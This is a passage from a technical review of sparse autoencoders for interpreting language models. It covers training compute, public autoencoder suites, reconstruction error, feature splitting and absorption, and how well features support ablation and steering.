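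The largest autoencoder in "Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" had 16 million features and was trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. OpenAI has not disclosed the length of GPT-4's activation vectors. If they had 12,288 entries, as GPT-3's do, the autoencoder would have had about 400 billion parameters for a single layer, more than twice as many as GPT-3. OpenAI split it into 512 parts across its hardware, but training it to convergence still required too much compute. The 16.8-million column in the table is therefore an extrapolation.

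Gao and colleagues tested whether single features could predict known properties of text, such as its sentiment or language. In the 16-million-feature autoencoder, features that could do this began to develop only after about 10 billion training tokens. If training stops too early, an experimenter might find no feature for one of these properties, even if the language model uses it.

### Choosing a width for Claude 3 Sonnet

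Templeton and colleagues also had to choose between more features and more training. For a fixed vector length, the compute needed is proportional to the number of features times the number of training steps. They trained many SAEs with different numbers of features and steps, and found which combination gave the lowest training loss for each amount of compute. As compute increased, the best number of features grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They extrapolated this trend to set the training length of their 34-million-feature SAE, and used a similar trend to choose its learning rate.

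Gao and colleagues call minimising the loss for a given amount of compute "arguably unprincipled" for autoencoders. It makes sense for developers of a language model, who want accurate predictions. But interpretability researchers want good features, and a wider dictionary can reach a lower error more easily without having better features. Gao and colleagues would ideally train for longer than the run that reaches a given error with the least compute, though not all the way to convergence. Templeton and colleagues acknowledge that the loss is an imperfect guide, but they used it because SAEs with a low loss tended to have interpretable features and to do well on other measures.

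Part of the training compute also went to features that never became useful. About 2% of features were inactive in the 1-million-feature SAE, 35% in the 4-million one and 65% in the 34-million one. Going from 4 million to 34 million features increased the compute for each training step eightfold but the number of active features only about 4.3 times, from 2.7 million to 11.7 million.

Gao and colleagues greatly reduced this waste with two changes. They started each feature's encoder weights in the same direction as its decoder weights, and they added a training term that trains inactive features to reconstruct what the active ones missed, which increased training compute by about 10%. Only 7% of the features in their 16-million-feature autoencoder were inactive, compared with up to 90% in their tests without such measures.

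### The public suites

Most researchers outside the large companies rely on SAEs that others have trained. One such collection, Gemma Scope, has more than 400 SAEs, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity levels. Lieberum and colleagues report that producing them took over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3 and required storing about 20 pebibytes (22.5 petabytes) of activations.

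The formulas roughly reproduce that figure. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. Summing 12*dm* over Gemma Scope's configurations, with five sparsity levels each, gives about 6 × 10²², or 19% of GPT-3's total. Running the three Gemma models once over the text would take only about 1% of the compute used to train the SAEs. Most of the compute was therefore due to the number of autoencoders. At the speed Lieberum and colleagues report, training a single SAE with 131,000 features on 8 billion tokens takes only about a day on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips.

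*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to the Gemma 3 models. Google DeepMind reported that the new suite required about 110 petabytes of storage, five times as much as the first, and that it has over a trillion trained parameters. The suite also includes cross-layer transcoders like those Anthropic used on Claude 3.5 Haiku. In these, a feature in one layer can write to every later layer, so the number of decoder matrices grows with the square of the number of layers. A 26-layer model needs 351 of them, whereas ordinary transcoders would need 26. McDougall and colleagues trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, with 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

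Two other suites cover models from outside Google. *Llama Scope* (2024) has 256 autoencoders for Llama 3.1 8B. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), from the Qwen team, has 14 groups of autoencoders for seven models, or 544 autoencoders if each layer is counted separately.

| Suite | Language models | Coverage | Dictionary widths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 to 131,000; up to 1 million at selected layers |
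| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 27B | Three layers | 131,000 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Every layer, three sites | 16,000 and 262,000; up to 1 million at four layers |
| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | Every layer, three sites | 32,000 and 128,000 |
| Qwen-Scope | Seven models, from 1.7B to 35B | Every layer, residual stream only | 32,000 to 128,000 |

The two largest Qwen models by total parameters are mixtures of experts that use only about 3 billion parameters on each token. Running them therefore takes little compute, and the autoencoders account for nearly all of the total. For the 30-billion-parameter model, training the widest autoencoders on all 48 layers takes about 26 times as many operations per token as running the model.

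Qwen-Scope's section on training gives no token budget, and the company trained on text from its own collection. This makes the results harder to reproduce, as *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out. That project instead trained SAEs for instruction-tuned Qwen3 models on public text. The Qwen team also discarded activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable, but *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that the threshold is unspecified. An outside researcher who repeats the training to test whether a feature recurs would have to guess both the training data and the threshold.

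SAEs on small models have been trained on about as many tokens as SAEs on much larger ones. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (2026) lists 8.2 billion tokens for EleutherAI's SAEs on Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, about as many as Lieberum and colleagues used for each SAE on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma. Another public set of ReLU SAEs was trained on 2 billion tokens. Because wider dictionaries need more tokens, equal token budgets probably leave the larger models' SAEs further from convergence, which could distort comparisons between model sizes.

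### The largest models with public autoencoders

Public SAEs for models much above 30 billion parameters cover very few layers. The interpretability company Goodfire released one for Llama 3.3 70B (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). It reads only layer 50 and has an average of 121 active features. The largest language model with public SAEs appears to be DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire's *Under the Hood of a Reasoning Model* announced two SAEs for it and described them as the first public ones for any model of that size.

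R1 is also a mixture of experts. It uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters per token, which greatly reduces the computation needed to run it, but the hardware still has to hold all of them in memory. For Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters, Goodfire modified a standard inference server (software built to run models efficiently for many users) to save activations, and collected 3 billion of them overnight. In June 2026, Goodfire's list of public models included the SAEs for R1 and the Llama models but none for Kimi K2.

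Computation is thus no longer the main obstacle to studying one layer of a very large model. Covering every layer is still much more work, and some of the strongest causal evidence depends on it. With an SAE on a single layer, researchers can ablate or steer a feature and measure the output, but they can't follow its effect through features in later layers. Marks and colleagues traced verb agreement through SAEs on every layer of Pythia-70M, and Lieberum and colleagues built a comprehensive suite of SAEs because they considered one essential for this kind of analysis.

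### Ways to cut the cost

*Sparse kernels* are low-level programs that skip multiplications by zero. In a TopK autoencoder, only *k* features are active on a token, so five of the six matrix products need only a small part of the matrices. The sixth, in the encoder, still has to compute every feature's value to find the largest ones. In theory this cuts the computation from 12*dm* to about 2*dm* operations per token. In the worked example, training the million-feature SAE would take 7.5 billion operations per token instead of 45 billion, and running Gemma would again take more computation than training the SAE. Sparse kernels perform the same calculation, so the features are no worse, but they require specialised code, and the remaining encoder step still takes up much of the computation and memory. McDougall and colleagues used a variant to make the computation for their multi-layer autoencoders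 grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers instead of its square.

*Switch SAEs* reduce the encoder step as well. Mudide and colleagues divide the dictionary among *E* smaller autoencoders, called experts, and train a router that sends each activation vector to one of them. Only that expert computes its features, so the cost is

$$C_{\text{Switch}} \approx \frac{12\,dm}{E}$$

On GPT-2 Small, Switch SAEs often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary TopK SAEs with about a tenth of the computation, but they needed more features to do so. With the same number of features, they had higher error than TopK SAEs, though the gap narrowed as the dictionaries grew. The gap also depended on which activations the SAEs reconstructed. At layer 8, with 24,576 features, Switch SAEs with eight experts explained 98.7% of the variance in the residual stream, compared with 98.9% for TopK SAEs.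 For MLP outputs, the figures were 73.3% and 78.2%. In a single test on the residual stream of Gemma 2 2B, they were 95.5% and 96.1%.

Duplicate features are one likely reason for the higher error. If several experts receive text about the same concept, each has to learn its own feature for it. Between 5% and 10% of the features had a near-copy elsewhere in the dictionary, compared with almost none in TopK SAEs. Mudide and colleagues warn that these copies could complicate steering and the search for circuits, but they did not test this.

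Unlike redundant features in an ordinary SAE, copies in different experts are never active on the same vector, because only one expert handles each vector. Ablating the active copy therefore leaves no duplicate to replace it there. But the same concept may activate a copy in another expert at the next token, so a researcher who ablates one copy throughout a text would remove only part of the signal and could underestimate the concept's effect.

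Training autoencoders on fewer layers reduces the cost proportionally. Templeton and colleagues used only the residual stream at the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, partly because the residual stream is narrower than the MLP layers, and partly because they expected to find abstract features there. Their dictionary therefore has no features specific to the steps of a computation that happen at other layers.

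For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues took the autoencoders trained on the original models and trained them further on chat conversations. This was faster than starting from scratch, and it lets researchers compare each feature directly with its earlier version. This approach works best if instruction tuning leaves most features in place, as earlier results from Google DeepMind suggest. A concept that fine-tuning introduces may have no feature to start from, and a short second round of training may not create one.

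Reuse across layers raises a similar concern. McDougall and colleagues started their multi-layer autoencoders from features already trained on single layers. Joining the dictionaries gave them many features for the same concept at different layers, so they worked forwards through the model and skipped features that closely matched ones already chosen. After training, the decoder directions were still fairly similar to their starting points. McDougall and colleagues take this as a sign that the single-layer features were good approximations. It could also mean that training settled on a nearby solution. Comparing the result with an autoencoder trained from random weights would help to distinguish the two explanations.

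## What the autoencoder leaves out, and whether a wider one recovers it

An SAE rebuilds only part of each activation vector, and later layers can use the part it misses. Suppose a model's logit for the correct verb is 5 higher than for the incorrect one, with 3 of that difference coming through the SAE's features and 2 through the reconstruction error. Ablating every feature would still leave a gap of 2 that the features can't explain. The error therefore limits how much of a behaviour researchers can attribute to features, however carefully they test each one.

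### Measuring the loss

The simplest measure compares the SAE's error with the error from always predicting the average activation, x̄:

$$\text{unexplained variance} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert_2^2}$$

Unexplained variance counts all errors of the same size equally, although some may affect later layers much more than others. Researchers therefore also replace the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much the next-token loss rises. In Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues found that SAEs on the residual stream raised the loss more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, even though the unexplained variance was roughly the same. One likely reason is that the residual stream carries the combined output of all earlier layers, while an attention or MLP output is a single addition to it.

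A rise in loss is hard to judge by itself, so many papers report the share of the loss "recovered" relative to deleting the activation altogether:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{deleted}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

The usual way to delete the activation is to set it to zero. In a residual stream, this raises the loss so much that almost any reconstruction looks good by comparison. If the original loss is 2, the loss after zeroing is 12 and the loss with the SAE is 2.2, the score is 98%. If a milder baseline raised the loss only to 4, the same SAE would score 90%.

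*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports this score for GPT-2 Small with two baselines, zero and the average activation.

| Features | Squared error | Loss recovered (zero baseline) | Loss recovered (mean baseline) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 91.5% | 87.6% |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 96.5% | 94.9% |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 98.0% | 97.0% |

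The smallest dictionary has only as many features as the residual stream has dimensions, yet it scores over 90% with the zero baseline. Its squared error is more than twice that of the largest dictionary, but their scores differ by only 6.5 points.

Gao and colleagues proposed a more demanding measure: the compute needed to train a language model to the same loss. They replaced GPT-4's residual stream, five-sixths of the way through the model, with the copy from their 16-million-feature autoencoder. Measured against the zero baseline, the autoencoder recovered 98.2% of the loss. But the resulting loss was what they would expect from a model trained with about 10% of GPT-4's compute.

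A language model's loss falls slowly as compute grows, so a modest rise in loss corresponds to a large cut in compute. The 10% figure therefore does not mean that the features explain 10% of GPT-4's behaviour. The loss is also an average over ordinary text, and the damage to a particular ability could be much larger or smaller. Still, the figure shows that the damage can be substantial even when the score is 98.2%. The figure comes from a single layer, and replacing several at once would probably do more damage.

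For the Gemma 3 models, McDougall and colleagues report that wider dictionaries and more active features improved reconstruction but had little effect on how interpretable the features were. They do not convert these results into compute. The caption of their main graph names only the 1-billion-parameter model, so the graph doesn't show how reconstruction changes with model size.

### The dark matter of SAEs

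Widening the dictionary would solve the problem if the error consisted only of features that the SAE had no room for. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested how much of the error fits that description. They collected about 247,000 activations from each of several Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models and ran them through public SAEs. For each SAE, they then fitted a matrix *B* that estimates the error vector from the original activation, which divides the activation into three parts:

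$$x = \underbrace{\hat{x}}_{\text{SAE's copy}} + \underbrace{Bx}_{\text{linear error}} + \underbrace{(x - \hat{x} - Bx)}_{\text{nonlinear error}}$$

The matrix predicted between 15% and 72% of the variance in the error, depending on the SAE. A linear probe predicted the squared length of the error more accurately, explaining 70–95% of its variance. Wide SAEs tended to fail on the same passages as narrow ones.

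In the middle layers of the two Gemma models, wider SAEs reduced the linear error but left the nonlinear error about the same size, as long as the number of active features stayed fixed. In other layers, the nonlinear error fell slightly with width. Engels and colleagues suggest that the linear error contains the features a wider SAE would learn, and that the nonlinear error mostly consists of something else. They trained a new SAE on each error. The one trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the one trained on the linear error, and its features were about 5 percentage points less interpretable. These small differences are weak evidence that the two errors differ in kind.

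Both parts of the error affect the model's output. When Engels and colleagues added either part back to the SAE's reconstruction in Gemma 2 9B, it restored about as much of the lost performance as its size would suggest. A wider SAE of the same kind may never assign the nonlinear part to features.

They also tried a slower, more accurate way of choosing activations for the existing features, which reduced the total error by 3–5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. The nonlinear error was smaller in SAEs with more active features, but Gao and colleagues found that features became harder to explain by simple patterns of tokens as the number of active features rose. Increasing that number also made features better at predicting known properties of text and concentrated the effects of ablating them more on a few logits, until so many were active that the code was no longer sparse.

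### Error nodes in circuits

Circuit studies represent the autoencoder's reconstruction error as nodes, and researchers can estimate an error node's effect the same way they estimate a feature's. If copying in values from another prompt changes the output by 4 through features and by 2 through error nodes, a third of the effect passes through activity that the features don't capture.

An SAE can leave out a large share of what a model uses, even for a simple task in a tiny model. The verb-agreement circuit, for example, did much worse without its residual-stream errors. We can't infer the share for other circuits from that result, and McDougall and colleagues list how much SAEs miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem.

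Engels and colleagues tried to predict the SAE error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from the outputs of SAEs on the previous residual stream and on the attention and MLP layers that feed into layer 20. These outputs predicted at most about 10% of the error, so most of the error node would remain unexplained even in a circuit that included every labelled feature from earlier in the model.

### Feature splitting

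A wider dictionary may also split a broad feature into several more specific ones. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studied this by having Gemma 2 2B name the first letter of a word. One SAE had separate features for words that start with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L" instead of a single feature for both.

Splitting makes a single ablation look weaker than it should. Suppose half of the test words are lowercase, and ablating the lowercase feature removes 2 logits of support for the right answer on those words. The average effect over all the words is 1 logit. Researchers can correct for this by ablating both features together, since both have clear labels. Chanin and colleagues detect splits by training a classifier on one feature, then two, and so on, and looking for a jump in accuracy.

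### Feature absorption

Absorption is harder to notice. It occurs when one property always implies another. For example, if a word is "short", it starts with "S". An SAE could represent "short" with two active features, one for the word and one for its first letter. But it is sparser to use only one, by adding the first-letter direction to the "short" feature and switching off the "starts with S" feature on that word.

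Suppose the letter and the word have perpendicular directions *p* and *c*, each of length 1, so that the activation for "short" is *p* + *c*. Two separate features rebuild it with activations of 1 and 1, for a total of 2. A single feature pointing along *p* + *c* rebuilds it equally well with an activation of √2, or about 1.4. The single feature has a lower penalty whether training counts active features or adds up their activations.

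Chanin and colleagues confirmed this in a toy SAE with four known features. The SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but when one occurred only with another, the SAE absorbed the broader feature into the narrower one.

They found the same thing in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, where one feature seemed to detect words that start with "S". It was active on most such words but not on "short", where a different feature that responds to "short" in all its spellings was active instead. The "short" feature's decoder direction had only about a fifth of the main feature's similarity to the first-letter direction, but its activation was about five times as large, so it supplied a similar amount of first-letter information.

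This can make an ablation test badly misleading. For the word "short", zeroing the "starts with S" feature does nothing because its activation is already zero. Zeroing the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter, but that effect was no longer significant when the researchers removed the first-letter direction from the feature before ablating it. Someone who relied on the features' labels would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use first-letter information for this word, because the SAE has stored that information in the "short" feature.

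Unlike the backups and counterweights that make ablations misleading elsewhere, absorption is created by the SAE's training, and the language model itself may have only one signal. Ablating several "starts with S" features together would not help unless the group included the feature for "short". Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and concluded that changing the width or sparsity would not be enough to prevent it.

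### Matryoshka training

The nested dictionaries of Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian dolls, are meant to prevent absorption. The first group of features has to rebuild the activation by itself, then the first and second groups together, and so on. Training adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j} \lVert x - \hat{x}_{1:m_j} \rVert_2^2$$

where the copy numbered *j* uses only the first *m*ⱼ features. A small first group may have room for "starts with S" but not for "short". If its letter feature were switched off on "short", that group's copy would be worse, and a more specific feature in a later group could not make up for it. Broad features in the early groups therefore have a reason to stay active.

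McDougall and colleagues used this kind of training in Gemma Scope 2, but they still list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open question. It may also make dictionaries less repeatable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) compared several designs on Pythia-160M. At one width, with about 32 active features, Matryoshka and TopK SAEs both explained 90% of the variance, but on one measure of consistency across random seeds, Matryoshka scored 0.71 and TopK scored 0.84. ReLU SAEs explained only 84% of the variance but scored 0.90. Choosing the SAE with the best reconstruction could therefore produce features that are less likely to recur with a different seed.

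### Are there canonical units?

Splitting and absorption raise the question of whether any width gives the right list of features. Leask and colleagues call a list canonical if it is unique and complete and its features cannot be divided further. They tested SAEs for completeness and indivisibility.

To test completeness, the researchers moved features from a wider SAE into a narrower one and measured the change in reconstruction error. Features unlike any in the narrower SAE tended to reduce the error, which means they carried information that SAE lacked. In GPT-2 Small, 657 of the 1,536 features in the wider SAE had no close match in the 768-feature one. One of these was for the phrase "make sure", and the narrower SAE reconstructed activations much less accurately where that feature was active. Features that resembled existing ones tended to increase the error, because the combined SAE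 then represented the same information twice.

One way to test whether features can be divided is to train a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. A "meta-SAE" trained this way divided a feature for Albert Einstein into parts for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words starting with "E". If the division is right, ablating the Einstein feature also removes some of the model's general signal for "scientist", and the effect may have little to do with Einstein. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the decoder directions, so nearly half of what makes up these features may be specific to them.

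Training for sparsity again favours such combinations. An SAE can represent three colours and three shapes with six separate features, two of which are active for a blue square. A wider SAE can learn nine combined features, one for each pairing of colour and shape, and use only one at a time. Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a canonical list of features, and recommend trying several widths for each task.

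### The theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg reach a more hopeful conclusion in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (October 2026). They assume that every activation is a sum of a few "atoms" from a fixed list, and that the atoms' directions are distinct enough for their values to be read back from the activation. They prove that if the atoms occur in sufficiently varied combinations, this list is the only efficient dictionary, in the sense that any smaller dictionary that describes the activations exactly needs at least twice as many active features on some inputs.

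Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom, so the theory's main prediction concerns which ones they learn. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and *T*(*m*) the sum of these shares for all atoms except the *m* most common. With the right number of active features, a well-trained SAE of width *m* recovers atom *i* whenever

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

for some constant *C*. As the dictionary grows, *T*(*m*) shrinks and rarer atoms pass the test, while those that had already passed remain. Features should therefore persist as SAEs get wider, even if some of them disappear at intermediate widths.

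Peng and colleagues tested this with SAEs of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector for uses such as search. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature SAEs had a match in all five wider SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal component analysis, a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features, the median overlap was 1%.

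One feature split and then returned as the SAEs got wider. In a 512-feature SAE, it covered nearly all inputs beginning with "a". In a 2,048-feature SAE, the corresponding feature missed most inputs beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own features. At 131,072 features, those narrower features remained, but a general "a" feature again covered at least 93% of each group. The drop in coverage disappeared when the smaller SAEs were allowed as many active features as the largest, which suggests that too strict a sparsity limit causes much of the splitting.

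The two studies may differ because of how many features were active at once. In Leask and colleagues' SAEs for GPT-2, the average number of active features stayed between 35 and 44 while the width grew 128-fold. Peng and colleagues raised that number from 32 to 128. They would expect a wide SAE with too few active features to learn combinations, which they call molecules. They suggest that this happened in Claude 3 Sonnet, where features for several San Francisco landmarks had similar directions. If so, ablating the Golden Gate Bridge feature would also remove part of a shared signal for the city.

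The evidence for stable atoms has important gaps. The 70% figure is a share of the narrower SAE's directions, or about 2,900. That is roughly 2% of the largest dictionary, and the figure doesn't show whether the other 98% would persist at greater widths. The match threshold, a cosine similarity of 0.7, also allows two directions to differ by about 45 degrees.

More importantly for causation, the study tested only the output vectors of embedding models. No later layer uses those vectors to predict a next token, so the study could not measure how ablating a feature changes downstream behaviour. Peng and colleagues suggest residual streams as a natural next step.

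Even if the theory holds there, it may not determine what an ablation should show. When a narrow atom is active only alongside a broad one, the theory guarantees that an SAE recovers when each is active, but not its direction. Suppose the broad atom adds 2 to the output and the narrow one adds 3. An equally accurate dictionary can move some of the broad atom's direction from the narrow feature to the broad one, so that on the same input the broad feature adds 4 and the narrow one adds 1. Both features are still active on the same texts and the total is still 5, but ablating the narrow feature now lowers the output by 1 instead of 3.

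### Do more interpretable SAEs steer better?

Researchers choosing among several possible dictionaries might prefer the one whose features are easiest to understand. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether more interpretable dictionaries also give better control of the model. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, covering five designs and six levels of sparsity on Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B. To measure interpretability, they had a language model score how well short descriptions of the features predicted their activations. They measured steering with AxBench.

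The rank correlation between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298 (95% interval 0.159 to 0.419). Ignoring ties, the more interpretable SAE in a pair was also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was strongest, at 0.54, among SAEs with about 50 active features, and there was no reliable correlation among those with 160 or more. Sparse SAEs may therefore give researchers a better chance of finding interpretable features that also steer, but they leave the most out.

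The researchers then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. This raised steering scores by an average of 52.5% compared with filtering by Arad and colleagues' output score. Among the selected features, the correlation between interpretability and steering score fell to about zero. So researchers choosing features for their effect can't expect those from a more interpretable dictionary to steer better.

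However, the comparison is between whole SAEs, and one with a higher average score may still contain readable features that steer badly. Selection could also lower the correlation by making the steering scores more similar.

### Training for the effect on the output

A more direct approach is to train the SAE on what its copy does to the model. In end-to-end training, the model runs on the copy, and gradients pass back through the later layers to the SAE. McDougall and colleagues did this as a short final stage for a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs, minimising

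$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\text{MSE} + \alpha\beta\,\text{KL}}{1 + \beta}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{KL}}$$

MSE is the usual reconstruction error, and KL measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change when it runs on the copy. The factor α, which training treats as a constant, puts the two terms on the same scale, so β sets their relative weight. Setting β = 0 gives ordinary training, and at β = 1 the two terms count equally.

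The aim is to learn features that matter for the model's predictions, even if this means reconstructing less of the activation. This addresses a weakness of ordinary SAEs, which use features to represent any large variation in the activations, whether or not later layers respond to it. But the reconstruction might be an unnatural activation that later layers process differently and that only happens to give the same probabilities, as may also occur with some strong steering edits. Keeping MSE in the objective limits this risk by holding the reconstruction close to the real activation.

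End-to-end training also weakens the independent check that Bricken and colleagues valued in ordinary SAEs. It rewards a dictionary for reproducing the model's output, so a good match is partly a result of the training itself. Researchers therefore need tests that training did not optimise for, such as patching single features between matched prompts.
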